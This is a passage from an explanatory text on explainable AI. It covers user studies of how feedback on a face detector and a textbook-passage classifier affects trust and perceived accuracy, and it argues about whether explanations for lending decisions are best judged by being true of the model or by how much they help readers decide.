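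In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images from a supposed face detector. Half only marked each result as right or wrong, and half also corrected the boxes around the faces. Independently of this, half believed the system was updating between rounds. The other two experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that mattered most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also edited the list of words. One of these experiments had 144 crowd workers, and the other had 94 students and varied the order of the passages.

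| | Faces | Textbook passages (both experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | none detected | none detected |
| Effect on estimated accuracy | not significant (*p* = 0.050) | none detected |
| Effect on whether the system seemed to get better or worse | more negative | not reported |
| Estimated accuracy over the three rounds, in all groups | fell | rose |

According to the abstract, giving feedback on the faces lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. This effect appeared in an earlier study by the same researchers but not in the new analysis, even though two of its four groups consist of the earlier study's data. The only significant effect of feedback type was that people who corrected the boxes thought the system had gotten worse. Whether they believed it was learning from them made no detectable difference.

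Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious mistakes makes errors memorable, while choosing the most relevant words feels more like teaching the system one's own view. They acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity within an experiment, and the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, the text system gave reasons, while the face detector only drew boxes.

The system's accuracy was constant, but people's estimates of it drifted up in the text task and down in the other. Feedback can't explain the rise, because people who gave none also thought the system was improving. This drift is a reason for caution when evaluating explanations by asking users what they think of them.

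### When nobody has fixed a task

A lender often can't know what readers will do with its explanations. An applicant wants to know what to change, an officer wants to know whether to trust an approval, and an auditor wants to know whether the model uses something it shouldn't. One solution is to specify an explanation only by what it truly states about the model. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) grades small language models as explainers in this way, regardless of what readers do with the explanations. It checks whether the cited features force the decision, whether the set is minimal, and how many more features it has than the shortest abductive explanation.

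Such a guarantee still holds when the world changes. The set {*x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₄} forces approval whether 40 or 60 per cent of those applicants repay, although its value to the officer falls from four points to nothing. Requiring explanations to be true also excludes those that help by accident. The random heatmaps were nearly as good as the real ones when judged only by their effect on decisions, but they would have misled an auditor who used them to find out what the classifier relied on.

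One reason to specify an explanation by what it enables the user to do is that several explanations of the same decision can be true. A's whole file guarantees approval, and so does each of A's two abductive explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing what the reader needs. Even the usual preference for the shortest explanation rests on a guess about readers, and MIPlain's rules show that a true explanation can leave them worse off. Guo, Ustun and Hullman accordingly argue that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve people's understanding.

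They also have a partial answer for cases where the payoffs are unknown. Suppose the officer can approve an application, refuse it, or refer it to a senior colleague for a fixed payoff. The table shows her best average payoff with each of the two explanations from the start of this section.

| Payoff for a referral | No explanation | Groups at 95% and 65% | Groups at 90% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
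| She can't refer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The explanation that was worthless at first is the better one in the last row. Guo, Ustun and Hullman rank explanations without knowing the payoffs, using a theorem that reduces every payoff to simple choices, each with a threshold probability at which the best action changes. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any decision about the same state. Here each explanation does better at some thresholds, so the method gives no ranking. They also propose scoring an explanation by its worst case over all thresholds. Both explanations would score zero, because neither would change what the officer does at a threshold of 99 per cent.

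The method also requires someone to fix the state. If the state is whether an applicant repays, the method covers every payoff that depends on repayment, but not B's question, which is about how the model would respond to a different application. For B, truth makes an explanation useful. If B can either find a guarantor or offer more collateral, "a guarantor would reverse the decision" is useful advice because it is true of *f*. For the officer, an explanation can be true of *f* without being useful, because nothing that is true of *f* alone shows who will repay. A lender that doesn't know its readers' tasks therefore has good reason to insist on true explanations, since B and the auditor depend on them, but it can't claim that its explanations improve decisions on a task until it has tested people on that task.
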